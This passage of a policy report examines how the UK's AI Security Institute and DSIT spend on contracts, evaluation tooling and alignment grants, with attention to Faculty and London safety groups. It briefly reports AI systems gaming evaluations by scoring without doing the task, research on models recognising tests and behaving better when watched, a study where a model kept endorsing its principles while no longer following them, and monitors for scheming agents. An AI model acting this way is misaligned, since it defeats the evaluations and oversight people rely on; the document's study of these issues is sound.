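When DSIT advertises work, it often gives a price range, and the top of the range stays in the notice after the award, where it is easily mistaken for a payment. Capgemini's contract has a listed maximum of £4.5 million but an award value of £1,875,000 (Contracts Finder, 2025). For Smarter Society, the maximum was £5.3 million and the award £2.3 million (Contracts Finder, 2025). The maximums for these two and Faculty's survey of safeguards add up to £10.7 million, more than twice what DSIT awarded.

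DSIT also published two notices for the Faculty survey on 13 November 2024, with the same dates and the same award value of £298,630. The notice on Contracts Finder (2024) gives a maximum of £900,000, while DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) gives £600,000. Both refer to the same order form, although they describe the work differently and so look like separate contracts. Faculty's 2023 contract is also easy to count twice, because DSIT entered it in both government registers.

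Contract changes cause further confusion. DSIT priced Gryphon Scientific's contract in dollars and raised it by half, from $334,523 to $501,785. In pounds, the rise was only 47%, from £267,618 to £392,487, because DSIT used a different exchange rate for the extension. DSIT's *Variation to Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety* (2024) also wrongly replaces the contract's signing date with its new expiry date. For Pattern Labs, officials changed one field on Contracts Finder (2024) to £293,151 but left another at the original £195,434.

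The registers can even differ on how DSIT chose a supplier. On Find a Tender, DSIT justified the Trail of Bits contract as a direct award to the only capable firm, but Contracts Finder lists it as an order under a framework agreement. The registers are also unreliable on supplier size. DSIT marked Pattern Labs as a small or medium-sized business in one register but not in the other, and Contracts Finder (2023) lists Advai, a start-up, as not being a small or medium-sized business.

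The suppliers' addresses mainly affect the estimate of London's share. DSIT listed Trail of Bits in London, although it is a New York firm. DSIT listed Prolific in Delaware because it contracted with the company's American arm, but Prolific was founded in Oxford and has its main office in London. Smarter Society shares its London address with a mail-forwarding service, so its staff may work elsewhere. London's share would be 63% with Prolific included and 37% with neither Prolific nor Smarter Society. Neither change affects the 7% that went to Faculty and Advai.

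### Missing contracts and unconfirmed payments

The 20 contracts are not the full list. DSIT named the Trail of Bits work "Phase 1B, Month 2-3", which implies an earlier phase that the £406,100 may not cover. DSIT also gave Faculty another order in December 2024 whose subject it redacted, and the total leaves out its value. Stotles lists the chemistry benchmark award without a supplier or a price.

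Some contracts are hard to find by title because officials filled in that field incorrectly. Prolific's is called "5000000", FutureHouse's "235084" and SaferAI's "Justification".

Only one contract in the table began in 2026, probably in part because contracts are published late. DSIT did not publish the Smarter Society award until October 2025, almost a year after the work started and more than six months after it was due to end. In June 2026, however, DSIT (2026) promptly announced a short extension of the security and programme support that the firm Avella Security provides to AISI, though its summary gives no value. The word "continuation" in the title suggests there was an earlier contract, which is not in the table.

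DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) records the biggest related award of 2026, which did not come from AISI. It gave £10.5 million over four years to the National Physical Laboratory, the national centre for measurement science, to develop tests for AI systems and help companies that check them. DSIT's payment lists class the laboratory as a public corporation, so this money stayed in the public sector. Because the laboratory is in Teddington, in Greater London, adding its contract to the table would raise London's share to 60%, though none of the money went to an independent safety organisation. Find a Tender also carries a second notice for the same award, and counting both would wrongly double the total to £21 million.

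The £27.7 million is the value of the contracts, and how much of it DSIT has paid remains unconfirmed. DSIT publishes monthly lists of payments over £25,000, but with long delays. It added the figures for September 2025 to the government's data website on 31 July 2026, ten months after that month ended. The lists give the supplier and the budget that paid, but not the contract, so a search by supplier would wrongly add unrelated payments to AISI's spending. In January 2025, for example, DSIT paid Faculty £25,000 from the budget of the Government Office for Science, which has nothing to do with AISI's contracts. Two months later, DSIT paid Deloitte £303,840 for help with organisational change and Capgemini £96,098 for technical support to its commercial team.

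The contracts in the table that began in 2025 are worth £18.7 million, or 28% of the £66 million AISI now receives each year, though several run for longer than a year. The rest of the budget cannot all go on contracts missing from the table, because it also pays for staff, computing and grants. But if AISI spent a tenth of one year's budget on such contracts, they would add £6.6 million to the total and could change the shares considerably.

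### Faculty

Faculty, founded in 2014, is the only London organisation in the safety cluster with several published AISI contracts, but AISI was never a large part of its business. The Guardian's *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* (Jolly, 2025) reported that Faculty resells other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, and does not develop its own. The article, reprinted by Rainbow Radio as *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025), put Faculty's sales at £32 million in the year to March 2024. The two AISI contracts that began in that year were worth £1.54 million, so AISI accounted for under 5% of sales even if Faculty received all the money before the year ended.

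Government as a whole was much more important to Faculty, which had won public contracts worth at least £26.6 million, including work for the NHS and the education and health departments. That sum covers several years, so it cannot be compared directly with one year's sales, but the article called it a significant source of revenue. Faculty also has unusually close political ties. It analysed data for the Vote Leave campaign before the Brexit referendum. During the pandemic, Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's adviser, gave it government work and brought its chief executive, Marc Warner, into meetings of the government's scientific advisory panel. According to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, Faculty also placed a member of staff inside DSIT.

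By March 2025 Faculty had about 70 people in its defence unit, which had not existed four years earlier (Coulter, 2025, *Faculty AI's defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech*). Its early projects for the Ministry of Defence's AI centre included reducing the amount of data that satellites send back to Earth. Faculty later worked with Hadean, another British company, on identifying and tracking subjects from drones and on drone swarms. The Guardian understood that this work did not include weapons targeting. Faculty would not say whether it worked on drones that could use lethal force, citing confidentiality agreements.

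Faculty's work with AI developers is the more direct concern for AISI. Faculty tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release while selling services based on OpenAI's models, and it later agreed with the French developer Mistral that each would introduce the other to potential clients. AISI meanwhile hired Faculty to map the weaknesses and safeguards of selected closed-source AI systems. DSIT did not name the systems, but the category includes OpenAI's. A firm in this position might be lenient with a developer whose products it sells, or use what it learned for AISI to win other business.

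Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, said companies with as broad a range of AI work as Faculty's had "questions to answer" about how they kept their advice to AISI unbiased. The Green peer Natalie Bennett objected to one company winning many government AI contracts while also testing models for AISI, which she compared to being both poacher and gamekeeper.

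The government had argued that Faculty was "not conflicted through the development of their own model". This is true, and it sets Faculty apart from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it does not address Faculty's income from reselling another company's model. Faculty replied that it had worked on AI safety for a decade, had rigorous ethical policies and followed the Ministry of Defence's guidelines on AI. It did not say which companies' models it had tested. DSIT declined to discuss individual contracts. At least one of Faculty's contracts restricts reuse, which gives AISI some protection against the misuse of inside knowledge but would not help it detect a lenient test. None of the critics pointed to a result that Faculty had distorted.

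Faculty's head of defence, Andrew van der Lem, was relaxed about the publicity and told Coulter that many people had treated the Guardian story as an advertisement. He said that staff could opt out of defence projects and that dozens of the company's about 400 employees might do so, but that nobody had threatened to resign over the work.

Faculty has since lost its independence for a reason unrelated to AISI. The global consultancy Accenture agreed to buy it on 6 January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push*, 2026). Accenture completed the purchase on 16 March for an undisclosed price, and Warner became Accenture's chief technology officer as well as Faculty's head (Accenture, 2026). Faculty's staff of just over 400 joined a group of about 784,000. Any new AISI contract with Faculty would therefore go to part of a company for which even the £1.84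 million Faculty won between 2023 and 2024 would be trivial.

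## How the institute tried to create a supply of evaluations

By autumn 2024, AISI wanted more tests than its existing suppliers were building, and began spending money to enlarge the market. It opened a fund for outside evaluations, hired a consultancy to help find partners, and paid to maintain a free public collection of tests. DSIT ran a parallel effort for the wider business of checking AI systems, most of which has little to do with frontier models.

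### The evaluation fund and the bounty

When DSIT (2025) published Smarter Society's £2.3 million contract to administer the fund, it explained that AISI needed outside evaluations "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". DSIT did not say how much of the money was the firm's fee, so the amount that reached people who build evaluations is unknown.

The contract began on 21 October 2024, and by early November AISI was advertising a bounty for new evaluations. Its announcement did not mention Smarter Society, but the dates are close enough that the firm probably handled at least some of the payments.

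AISI asked for tests of whether a model could carry out risky tasks on its own, such as copying itself across the internet. It also asked for agent scaffolding, the tools, prompts and error handling that help a model get through a long task. Evaluators need good scaffolding because a model tested without it may seem less capable than a determined user could make it.

Applicants sent in a design, which a member of AISI's technical staff reviewed. If the design passed, the applicant received £2,000 for computing and built the evaluation. AISI paid the bounty only if the result met its criteria. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, with more for exceptional work. That implies about 30 hours of work for a £3,000 task at the lower rate and 75 hours for a £15,000 task at the higher rate.

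These terms suited individuals with another income better than they suited organisations. A team costing £30,000 a month would have needed two successful tasks at the top of the normal range every month to break even, and it would have borne the cost of any that failed. AISI had until 19 January 2025 to reply to applicants and would accept nothing after 15 March, so someone who heard on the last day had only eight weeks. The end of the financial year probably explains the short timetable, since Smarter Society's contract ended on 31 March.

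AISI extended the first deadline by two weeks because more people were interested than it had expected. It is much less clear how many evaluations it got. At £15,000 each, £2.3 million would pay for about 150 tasks, before any fee for Smarter Society is deducted. But AISI's announcement came before there were any results, and DSIT's belated contract notice described only the fund's aims. Neither gave the winners' names or the number of tests AISI accepted.

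### A consultancy between AISI and the specialists

Capgemini's £1,875,000 contract started in December 2024, two months after Smarter Society's, and both ended on the same day. DSIT (2025) wrote that AISI was "seeking to stimulate the wider safety research marketplace", partly by contracting a series of partners to develop evaluations. It wanted a "Strategic Business Partner" to help, and emphasised flexibility and pace. The contract lasted a little over three months, so it was worth about £550,000 a month, roughly what DSIT agreed to pay Rethink Priorities for all of its private cyber tasks.

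A consultancy of Capgemini's size can quickly supply people to look for specialists, draft specifications, compare bids and chase late work, which AISI's researchers would otherwise have to do themselves. It would not normally know more about dangerous capabilities than those researchers. If it also subcontracts the work, a five-person group can avoid joining a government list and leave most of the insurance and reporting to the larger firm. DSIT did not say whether Capgemini would subcontract.

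An intermediary takes a share of the money and makes the spending harder to trace. It can also separate the researchers who need a test from the people building it, who may have to explain technical choices to a project manager. DSIT marked the contract as unsuitable for voluntary and social enterprises, although some nonprofits in the field probably knew the small evaluators better than Capgemini did.

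DSIT published no deliverables for the contract, so its effect has to be judged from what came later. The 18 bids for AISI's cyber partnership in July 2025 may be a sign of a growing market. But a month later, a contract of equal value to supply participants for human studies drew only two bids.

### How an evaluation works in Inspect

There is far more evidence of use for the AI Security Institute's free software than for either contract. In its documentation for Inspect, the institute describes an evaluation as a task with three parts: a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

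The dataset holds the samples, typically questions with their correct answers. The solver controls how the model attempts each one. A simple solver passes the question to the model and collects the reply, while a more elaborate one gives the model tools, instructions and several attempts. The scorer marks each result and combines the marks into a figure such as a success rate.

In a cyber test where a model has to find hidden text, the dataset would describe each practice computer and record the text hidden on it. The solver would let the model type commands on that computer, and the scorer would check whether the model's final answer contained the text. Marking is harder for tasks with no single right answer, such as planning a laboratory experiment, so the scorer may use a second model to grade the work against written criteria.

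Because the parts are separate, an evaluator can change one and keep the others. For example, running the same dataset with two solvers shows how much the scaffolding helps, and trying another company's model means changing one setting. A new group therefore doesn't have to write its own code to connect to each developer's models and to record and display the results.

By November 2024 more than 50 people had contributed to Inspect, including staff of AI companies and other national institutes (AI Security Institute). Other organisations have since built tools on it. The AI Security Institute lists some from Hugging Face and Transluce, as well as Anthropic's Petri, which automatically generates scenarios to test hypotheses about a model's alignment.

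### Arcadia Impact and the community collection

AISI built a collection of evaluations to run in Inspect, called Inspect Evals, with Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. It launched in November 2024 with dozens of tests in fields such as coding, mathematics and cyber security, according to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*. By September 2025 it had more than 90.

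Most of these tests began as published research, and the work is to turn the researchers' code into something other people can rely on. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, explain how Arcadia did this. It organised volunteers into groups that ran for five weeks, each with five to ten engineers and one project manager. A volunteer wrote a plan, had it reviewed, built the evaluation and then swapped work with a partner for checking. To validate a new version, Arcadia ran leading models on part of the test and investigated any score that differed from the original by more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common because researchers often leave out the exact settings they used.

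Volunteers were supposed to do their checks on the full test where possible, but because money was limited they often ran only a random sample that cost at most $100 or covered 10–20% of the questions. Abbas and colleagues admit that a sample can miss rare but important cases.

AISI paid for development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, paid for the coordination of the volunteers. In a funding appeal from autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact, a London safety nonprofit, put the value of its work for AISI since January at about £110,000, and expected £53,000 more for September to November. These contracts are not among the 20 in DSIT's published record above. Together the two sums come to less than a tenth of Capgemini's contract, which is too little to change the general picture.

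They were also too small for the job. Arcadia had asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from one and a half. AISI's budget was tight, and a new requirement to include VAT in the price reduced what was left, so the project had to manage with the equivalent of 1.2. Arcadia estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most contributors and fix most bugs promptly, and expected to have fewer than 45.

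Six AISI staff and two from its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had meanwhile told Arcadia that some evaluations in the collection crashed and others failed silently, for example because a tool was badly set up or a model had found a way to score points without doing the task. Users who did not trust an evaluation rechecked it themselves, which used up some of the time the shared collection was meant to save.

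Arcadia raised $50,000 from private donors to restore its capacity for those three months. One of them, Apollo Research co-founder Marius Hobbhahn, gave $10,000 and argued that a large funder should be providing hundreds of thousands or even millions. The donations brought the budget to £90,000, of which AISI supplied 59%. Donors were in effect subsidising a tool that AISI's own staff used when testing models. Although Arcadia is based in London, the project's technical lead, former AISI engineer Jay Bailey, was working from Australia, as were several colleagues.

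By September 2026 a different London nonprofit, Generality Labs, was maintaining the collection, according to the AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026). Bailey had earlier mentioned a restructure, so this may be much the same team under a new name. The maintainers now accept code only from people they have approved. Others can keep an evaluation on their own site and add it to a public register. This should reduce the maintainers' work, but it leaves more of the upkeep to researchers who may lose interest after publishing.

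### What a common standard makes easy to test

A shared tool also makes results easier to compare, because evaluators can give different models the same questions under the same conditions. Suppose two models answer 400 questions and score 62% and 58%. If an evaluator treats the scores as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −3 to 11 percentage points, so the models might be equally good.

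Abbas and colleagues recommend a paired analysis instead. The evaluator takes the difference between the models on each question, then finds the average and standard deviation (SD) of those differences. For N questions, the interval is the average difference ± 1.96 × SD/√N. If the models disagree on 40 questions and the first is right on 28 of them, SD is about 0.31. The interval shrinks to between 1 and 7 points without any extra questions, and the first model now looks better.

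The same convenience influences which tests people run. Arcadia gave priority to evaluations that were well established, came from major laboratories or academic groups, and had earlier results for comparison. These criteria make sense for a small team that cannot check everything, but they favour dangers that already have a benchmark. Abbas and colleagues themselves warn of "evaluation monocultures that miss important capability dimensions", and of errors that spread because everyone uses the same code. CAISI, for instance, based its version of one cyber benchmark on the copy in Inspect Evals.

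It is debatable how much of this is due to Inspect itself. Anyone can write an unusual solver or scorer for it, and Petri is very different from a list of questions with fixed answers. Still, work that a computer can run and mark fits the format best. A study of whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory needs human participants, and a judgement about how a power company would cope with a faulty model needs people who know the company. AISI has had to buy such work separately, from suppliers like Prolific and RAND Europe.

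Openness also lets developers train their models on the tests, which led AISI to order private cyber tasks. Bailey suggests that anyone publishing an evaluation should first ask whether they would mind AI companies training on it. They might welcome this for a test of moral reasoning but not for one of advanced mathematics.

### The assurance roadmap and its £11 million fund

DSIT's own market-building programme had a much broader target. Britain had 524 companies selling AI assurance in some form, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is a plan to improve their quality and help them grow. Ministers hoped that the market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give nearly the same figure but mistakenly date it to 2030.

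The government identified four obstacles. Customers could not tell good assurance from bad, and firms struggled to find people who understood both the technology and the law. Companies were often unwilling to show outsiders their systems. Investors had little reason to pay for new testing methods.

To raise quality, officials considered certifying individual practitioners, certifying methods such as a bias audit, or accrediting firms. They chose to start with practitioners because they thought best practice was still changing too quickly to certify methods and there were too few technical standards to accredit firms against. Even professional certification was some way off, so a consortium would first write a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills required, and an account of the information that assurance firms need from their clients.

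The consortium started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it, and the trade association techUK leads its industry group (techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026)). The consortium's three tasks are due in its first year, so frontier evaluators have not yet gained much from it. A certificate might help them win business from a bank or a hospital, but it would matter less to AISI, which can judge technical work for itself.

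The AI Assurance Innovation Fund looked more useful to these groups, because the government intended its £11 million for new ways of checking "high-capability AI systems". The government promised to open the first round for applications in spring 2026. DSIT's Fairness Innovation Challenge, a precedent for the fund, had given four teams working on bias just over £500,000 in total.

Before spring, however, most of the money appears to have gone to one recipient. In January 2026 the government announced the £10.5 million Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, described it as a central pillar of the fund. If the whole sum came out of the fund's £11 million, £500,000 was left for everyone else. With VAT, the centre's contract is worth £12.6 million, more than the fund.

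DSIT made the award without a competition, on the ground that only NPL could do the work. NPL has long experience in stating the uncertainty of a result, which AI testing does badly. It has much less experience in testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, which AISI and several small evaluators had started doing earlier.

The centre began its contract in April 2026 and has spent its first months largely on preparation. In September it asked for evidence on which testing problems to tackle first, with a deadline of 9 October (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). The programme for its official launch on 10 November included one panel with Advai's co-founder Chris Jefferson and another with an AISI deputy director. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* also promised details of "future funding and support opportunities", so NPL may pass some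 of its money on to firms. But no list of winners from the promised spring round has been published, and no London safety organisation is known to have received anything from the fund.

### Should AISI anchor demand?

Most of these programmes add to supply, but new suppliers still need customers. In *Assuring Growth*, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed that the government draw public and private investment into assurance technology. Later, in November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri put more weight on purchasing.

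They want AISI to help make Inspect the standard tool for public bodies, assurance firms and AI developers. New firms would then have lower costs, and British ones could hire people who already knew the software and work with the team that improves it. The advantage for British firms may be modest, because Inspect is free to everyone and much of its use is already abroad.

AISI would also help set requirements for "sovereign assurance", in which only domestic firms would check AI used in places such as power stations and water systems. The UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that met the requirements, and public buyers would choose from those firms. This might help a small London group more than another bounty would, because a certified evaluator could expect steadier work than a three-month contract provides and could show its certificate to private customers.

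The plan is premature by the government's own assessment, since officials had concluded only a year earlier that the market was not ready for accreditation. It also fits poorly with the reorganisation of July 2026. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) says that AISI is to move to the Cabinet Office, while the official in charge of policy on the growth of the AI sector works in the merged business department. Ministers would have to give an industrial task to a security body that is no longer in the same department as the people responsible for industry.

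Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the wider role should not overstretch AISI's technical staff, its most valuable asset, for example by turning the institute into a research funder. The bounty showed how that could happen, since a member of the technical staff had to review every application. By then, though, AISI was already funding research through its grants.

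## How research grants work and who sets their subjects

Researchers who apply to AISI for a grant propose their own projects, whereas under the contracts described so far, DSIT wrote the specification and suppliers bid to carry it out. AISI has opened three grant programmes since 2024. In all three, it chose the broad subjects and kept a large say in who won.

### What a recipient gets and owes

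*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives AISI's fullest account of its grant terms, and covers the largest programme. Recipients sign a funding agreement, which they usually cannot negotiate, that fixes the deliverables, milestones and payments. AISI describes the money as neither an unrestricted gift nor a contract. Recipients typically have a monthly call with an AISI researcher and write a final report. If they cannot finish the work, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back.

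Grants differ most from contracts in who owns the work. DSIT usually keeps the intellectual property under a contract, whereas a grant recipient owns whatever it creates and gives the funders a free worldwide licence to use it and let others use it. An evaluator with a grant could therefore sell its tests to a developer afterwards, although the government might already have passed them to someone else.

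Grantees have no guaranteed right to publish. AISI decides on restrictions case by case, depending on the project and who funds it, and tells applicants to check with the funder before sharing results. These terms are looser than DSIT's control over what RAND Europe publishes.

Grants are no easier on a small group's cash flow than contracts, because the funders pay monthly in arrears and make advance payments only in exceptional cases. The grants cover all eligible costs, including salaries and a share of the rent, but not lobbying, whether by a hired firm or the recipient's own staff, so a policy institute would have to keep its research separate from its campaigning. Researchers without an organisation can apply, and AISI may match them with a host that receives and manages the money.

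Subsidy law may also limit what an evaluator can receive. An organisation that sells goods or services on a market can count as an enterprise, and an enterprise may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three financial years. The limit does not generally apply to nonprofits, but a nonprofit that earns much of its income by selling evaluations could be a borderline case, because economic activity is part of the test.

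### The two smaller programmes

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | May 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Total | At most £4 million for the 20 awards | £5 million | £27 million |
| Size of award | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Usually £50,000 to £1 million |
| Open to | Universities, businesses and nonprofits | Universities and nonprofits | Universities, nonprofits and, on separate terms, companies |
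| Applications | Over 300 | Not stated | Over 800 |
| Awards | 20 | Not stated | 60 |

The Systemic AI Safety Grants fund research on what happens when AI spreads through hospitals, banks, transport and other systems that society depends on. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* explains that outsiders did most of the selection. Two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, led the assessment. More than 150 external reviewers cut the applications to 82, and a panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security firm NCC Group, judged those on merit and likely impact. AISI then chose the final 20. The winners' subjects were far from AISI's own tests of frontier models, ranging from AI in judicial decisions to the privacy risks of smart glasses and other wearable devices.

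The Challenge Fund was closer to AISI's daily work. It covered misuse, cyberattacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. AISI told applicants in *Grants* that their research could feed into real model testing. It particularly wanted proposals in its priority areas but would consider others. Applicants were meant to propose research that would not happen without the grant.

Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* put the fund at £5 million, enough for 25 awards at the maximum size or 100 at the minimum. In its Contracts Finder notice (2025), DSIT named no recipients, gave 1 April 2026 as both the start and end date, and marked the fund as unsuitable for voluntary and social enterprises, although nonprofits could apply.

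### Choosing the Alignment Project's 60 projects

Applications for the Challenge Fund closed on 1 August 2025, two days after AISI opened a much larger programme, the Alignment Project. It pays for research on how to make AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control. AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives applicants two questions to choose from: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try to do them.

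AISI published a list of narrower research areas under these questions. It wrote on the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers in the field, that it had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". It was therefore trying to change what researchers worked on, as well as funding work already under way. Each applicant had to name the priority area that fitted best. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria, which are relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team, and a proposal had to pass on all of them. AISI was open to subjects outside its list, but applicants proposing them would find it harder to show relevance.

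AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Each application described the problem and the proposed solution in up to 500 words. AISI's "research sponsors", experts who follow a project from the application stage, reviewed the applications. AISI then invited 101 applicants to write a full proposal.

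Each of those applicants then worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks. The sponsor could comment on the scope, methods, risks and budget, and checked the proposal a final time before the applicant submitted it. Applicants also had to clarify their "theory of change", the steps by which the research is supposed to make AI safer. For example, a mathematician with a promising theorem might have to explain which training method it would improve and how a developer could use it.

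The sponsors had no seat on the final assessment panel and could not tell applicants the result. AISI wanted to prevent them from arguing for projects they had helped to write. This is a sensible protection against favouritism, but it does little to limit AISI's influence over research subjects. By the time the panel met, sponsors had reviewed every proposal once and helped to revise it. An applicant hoping for up to £1 million has a strong reason to accept a sponsor's suggestions. Some of that influence is probably useful, since AISI wanted economists and mathematicians who had never worked on alignment, and they would need advice. Outsiders cannot tell how much the proposals changed without seeing the earlier drafts.

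In February 2026 AISI announced 60 awards, about 59% of the shortlist. If the whole £27 million went to them, the awards averaged £450,000, more than twice the maximum in either of the smaller programmes. One team, led by economists at Yale and MIT, is using the theory of incentives to study how to control AI systems. Another, at Stanford, is trying to make training outcomes more predictable. According to the ELLIS Institute (2026), DSIT is also paying for five researchers at a German institute to work full time for two years on whether models can detect that they are being tested. This matters to AISI because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in use.

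AISI also picked LawZero for a grant. Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit, and his other institute, Mila, already had a DSIT contract. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which AISI says will guide the fund's direction and research focus, so the founder of a funded organisation is also among those advising on what the fund supports. AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and there is no published evidence that Bengio had any part in the decision.

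The second round has not happened. In February 2026, ministers said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that it would open that summer. AISI has since closed applications and says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It also says it awarded more than £27 million in the first round, so the simplest explanation is that it had spent the fund. AISI expects to run further "academic" grant programmes. If these exclude nonprofits outside universities, London's independent groups will lose a source of money they only recently gained.

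### ARIA's programme

ARIA is a source of government funding separate from AISI. DSIT sponsors the agency, but ARIA is an independent public body. Its programme directors design their own programmes and can stop projects and move the money elsewhere. One programme, Safeguarded AI, funds research into mathematical ways to assure that an AI system is safe.

ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) reports that the agency changed parts of Safeguarded AI during the year to March 2026 to concentrate on technical foundations and tools for future approaches. A group funded by ARIA may therefore be less bound by AISI's priorities but more affected if one programme director changes their mind. ARIA and AISI are also less separate than their legal status suggests, since they signed a collaboration agreement in July 2025 and ARIA helps fund the Alignment Project.

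### Who won in London

London organisations led five of the 20 Systemic grants. King's College London won two, and Imperial College London and Queen Mary University of London won one each. The fifth went to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, for a study of AI-generated disinformation during security incidents and ways to reduce the risk of public disorder. University College London was a partner in a sixth project, led from Southampton. At £200,000 each, the five awards would total £1 million at most.

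Four of the five grants went to universities and one to a national research institute. None went to the evaluators, training groups or policy institutes that make up London's AI safety cluster. A company called Newton's Tree won a grant for work on the oversight of language models in medicine. Counting it as a London firm would add one independent recipient, but AISI's list gives no address for it and its field is health care.

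The method of selection may have contributed to this, since EPSRC mostly funds universities and its reviewers are used to judging academic proposals. The subject of the grants probably mattered more, because few of London's safety groups study hospitals or telephone networks. These figures cover only the Systemic grants. The Alignment Project suited the groups better and supported at least one of them, Arcadia Impact, the nonprofit that helped build AISI's collection of evaluations.

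### Research at Imperial and Arcadia

At Imperial, Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi received a Systemic grant for C3Infer, a framework for "compartmentalized, confidential, and certified" inference, the stage at which a trained model answers requests. A hospital, for example, might want a company's model to read its patient records without the company seeing them. The company might not want to hand over a model that the hospital could copy.

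In computer security, a compartmentalised system runs in isolated parts, so a break-in to one part does not expose the rest. A confidential system keeps data hidden even from the owner of the machine that processes it. Certification gives users evidence that the machine is running the software they expect. Techniques like these might also help outside evaluators, who often need to test models that developers will not allow outside their own computers.

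Arcadia's project tested a training method called alignment midtraining. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text and later fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour. The examples cannot cover every situation, so some developers add a stage in between, where they train the model on many documents about the principles it should follow. They hope it will then apply those principles in situations the examples leave out.

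Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a fictional world in which a model chooses one of five ships for a trading run. They trained one version on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then gave both versions 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice, so the examples alone did not indicate which motive was right. The method worked in this simple case. When the two motives later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time.

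They then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change, and the profit model's rate fell to 46%. The altered charter model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so an evaluator who only asked about its principles would have missed the change.

In another experiment, the researchers tested whether a model would follow rules it had read about by leaving two of the charter's rules out of the later examples and including five. Midtraining raised compliance with the two omitted rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Baines and colleagues concluded that there is too little public evidence to say the method solves the main difficulties of aligning powerful AI. They also warned that their version may differ from what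 the leading companies do, because the companies publish so little about it.

A developer using the method might prefer not to see this result, but developers help pay for the fund that supported the work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also supported it. The companies did not prevent the paper from appearing, though one paper is not enough to show that they have no influence.

### Money from the AI companies

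Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) backed the Alignment Project from the start. AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, almost half of the £12 million that AISI added to the fund then and about a fifth of the final £27 million. The government did not say how much Anthropic or Microsoft gave. If the £27 million includes the AWS credits in full, OpenAI and AWS together supplied 39% of it.

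The other backers include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, UK Research and Innovation (the parent body of EPSRC), and several philanthropies and investors. *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), an article in the trade publication Capacity, connected the new donations with wider questions about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on.

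OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process and only let AISI fund additional projects that had already passed expert review. AISI had set the subjects and collected the proposals months before the donation became public, which supports this claim. Renaissance Philanthropy, another member of the coalition, helps administer the grant.

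AISI's rules allow funders a larger role than OpenAI says it took. The application guidance lets each member of the coalition review and score proposals by its own criteria before the final decisions. At least one member also paid for particular projects. According to Amii (2026), an Alberta research institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR funded four Canadian researchers through its AI safety programme, including two at Amii who received $165,000 each. This was not improper, and it is natural for a Canadian public programme to fund Canadians, but the same rules would let a company favour research that suited it. AISI could remove most of the doubt about funders' influence by publishing who paid for each project and which funders scored it.

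The advisory board also has industry links. The UK government lists Sydney Levine as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. Companies that apply to the fund may face a more direct dependence, because they can be offered venture capital in exchange for a share of the business. A London start-up that accepted would have an investor with a lasting interest in its commercial success, whereas a university's funding relationship would end with its grant.

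The fund's effect on a safety organisation's dependence on industry depends largely on where else the organisation would get its money. Apollo Research has received a grant from the AI Safety Fund to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. The AI companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, runs that fund, which gave more than $5 million to Apollo and ten other recipients in one round (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Money that passes through AISI's reviewers is further from the companies' control than a grant like Apollo's, but it may be the first industry money received by a group previously funded by philanthropy.

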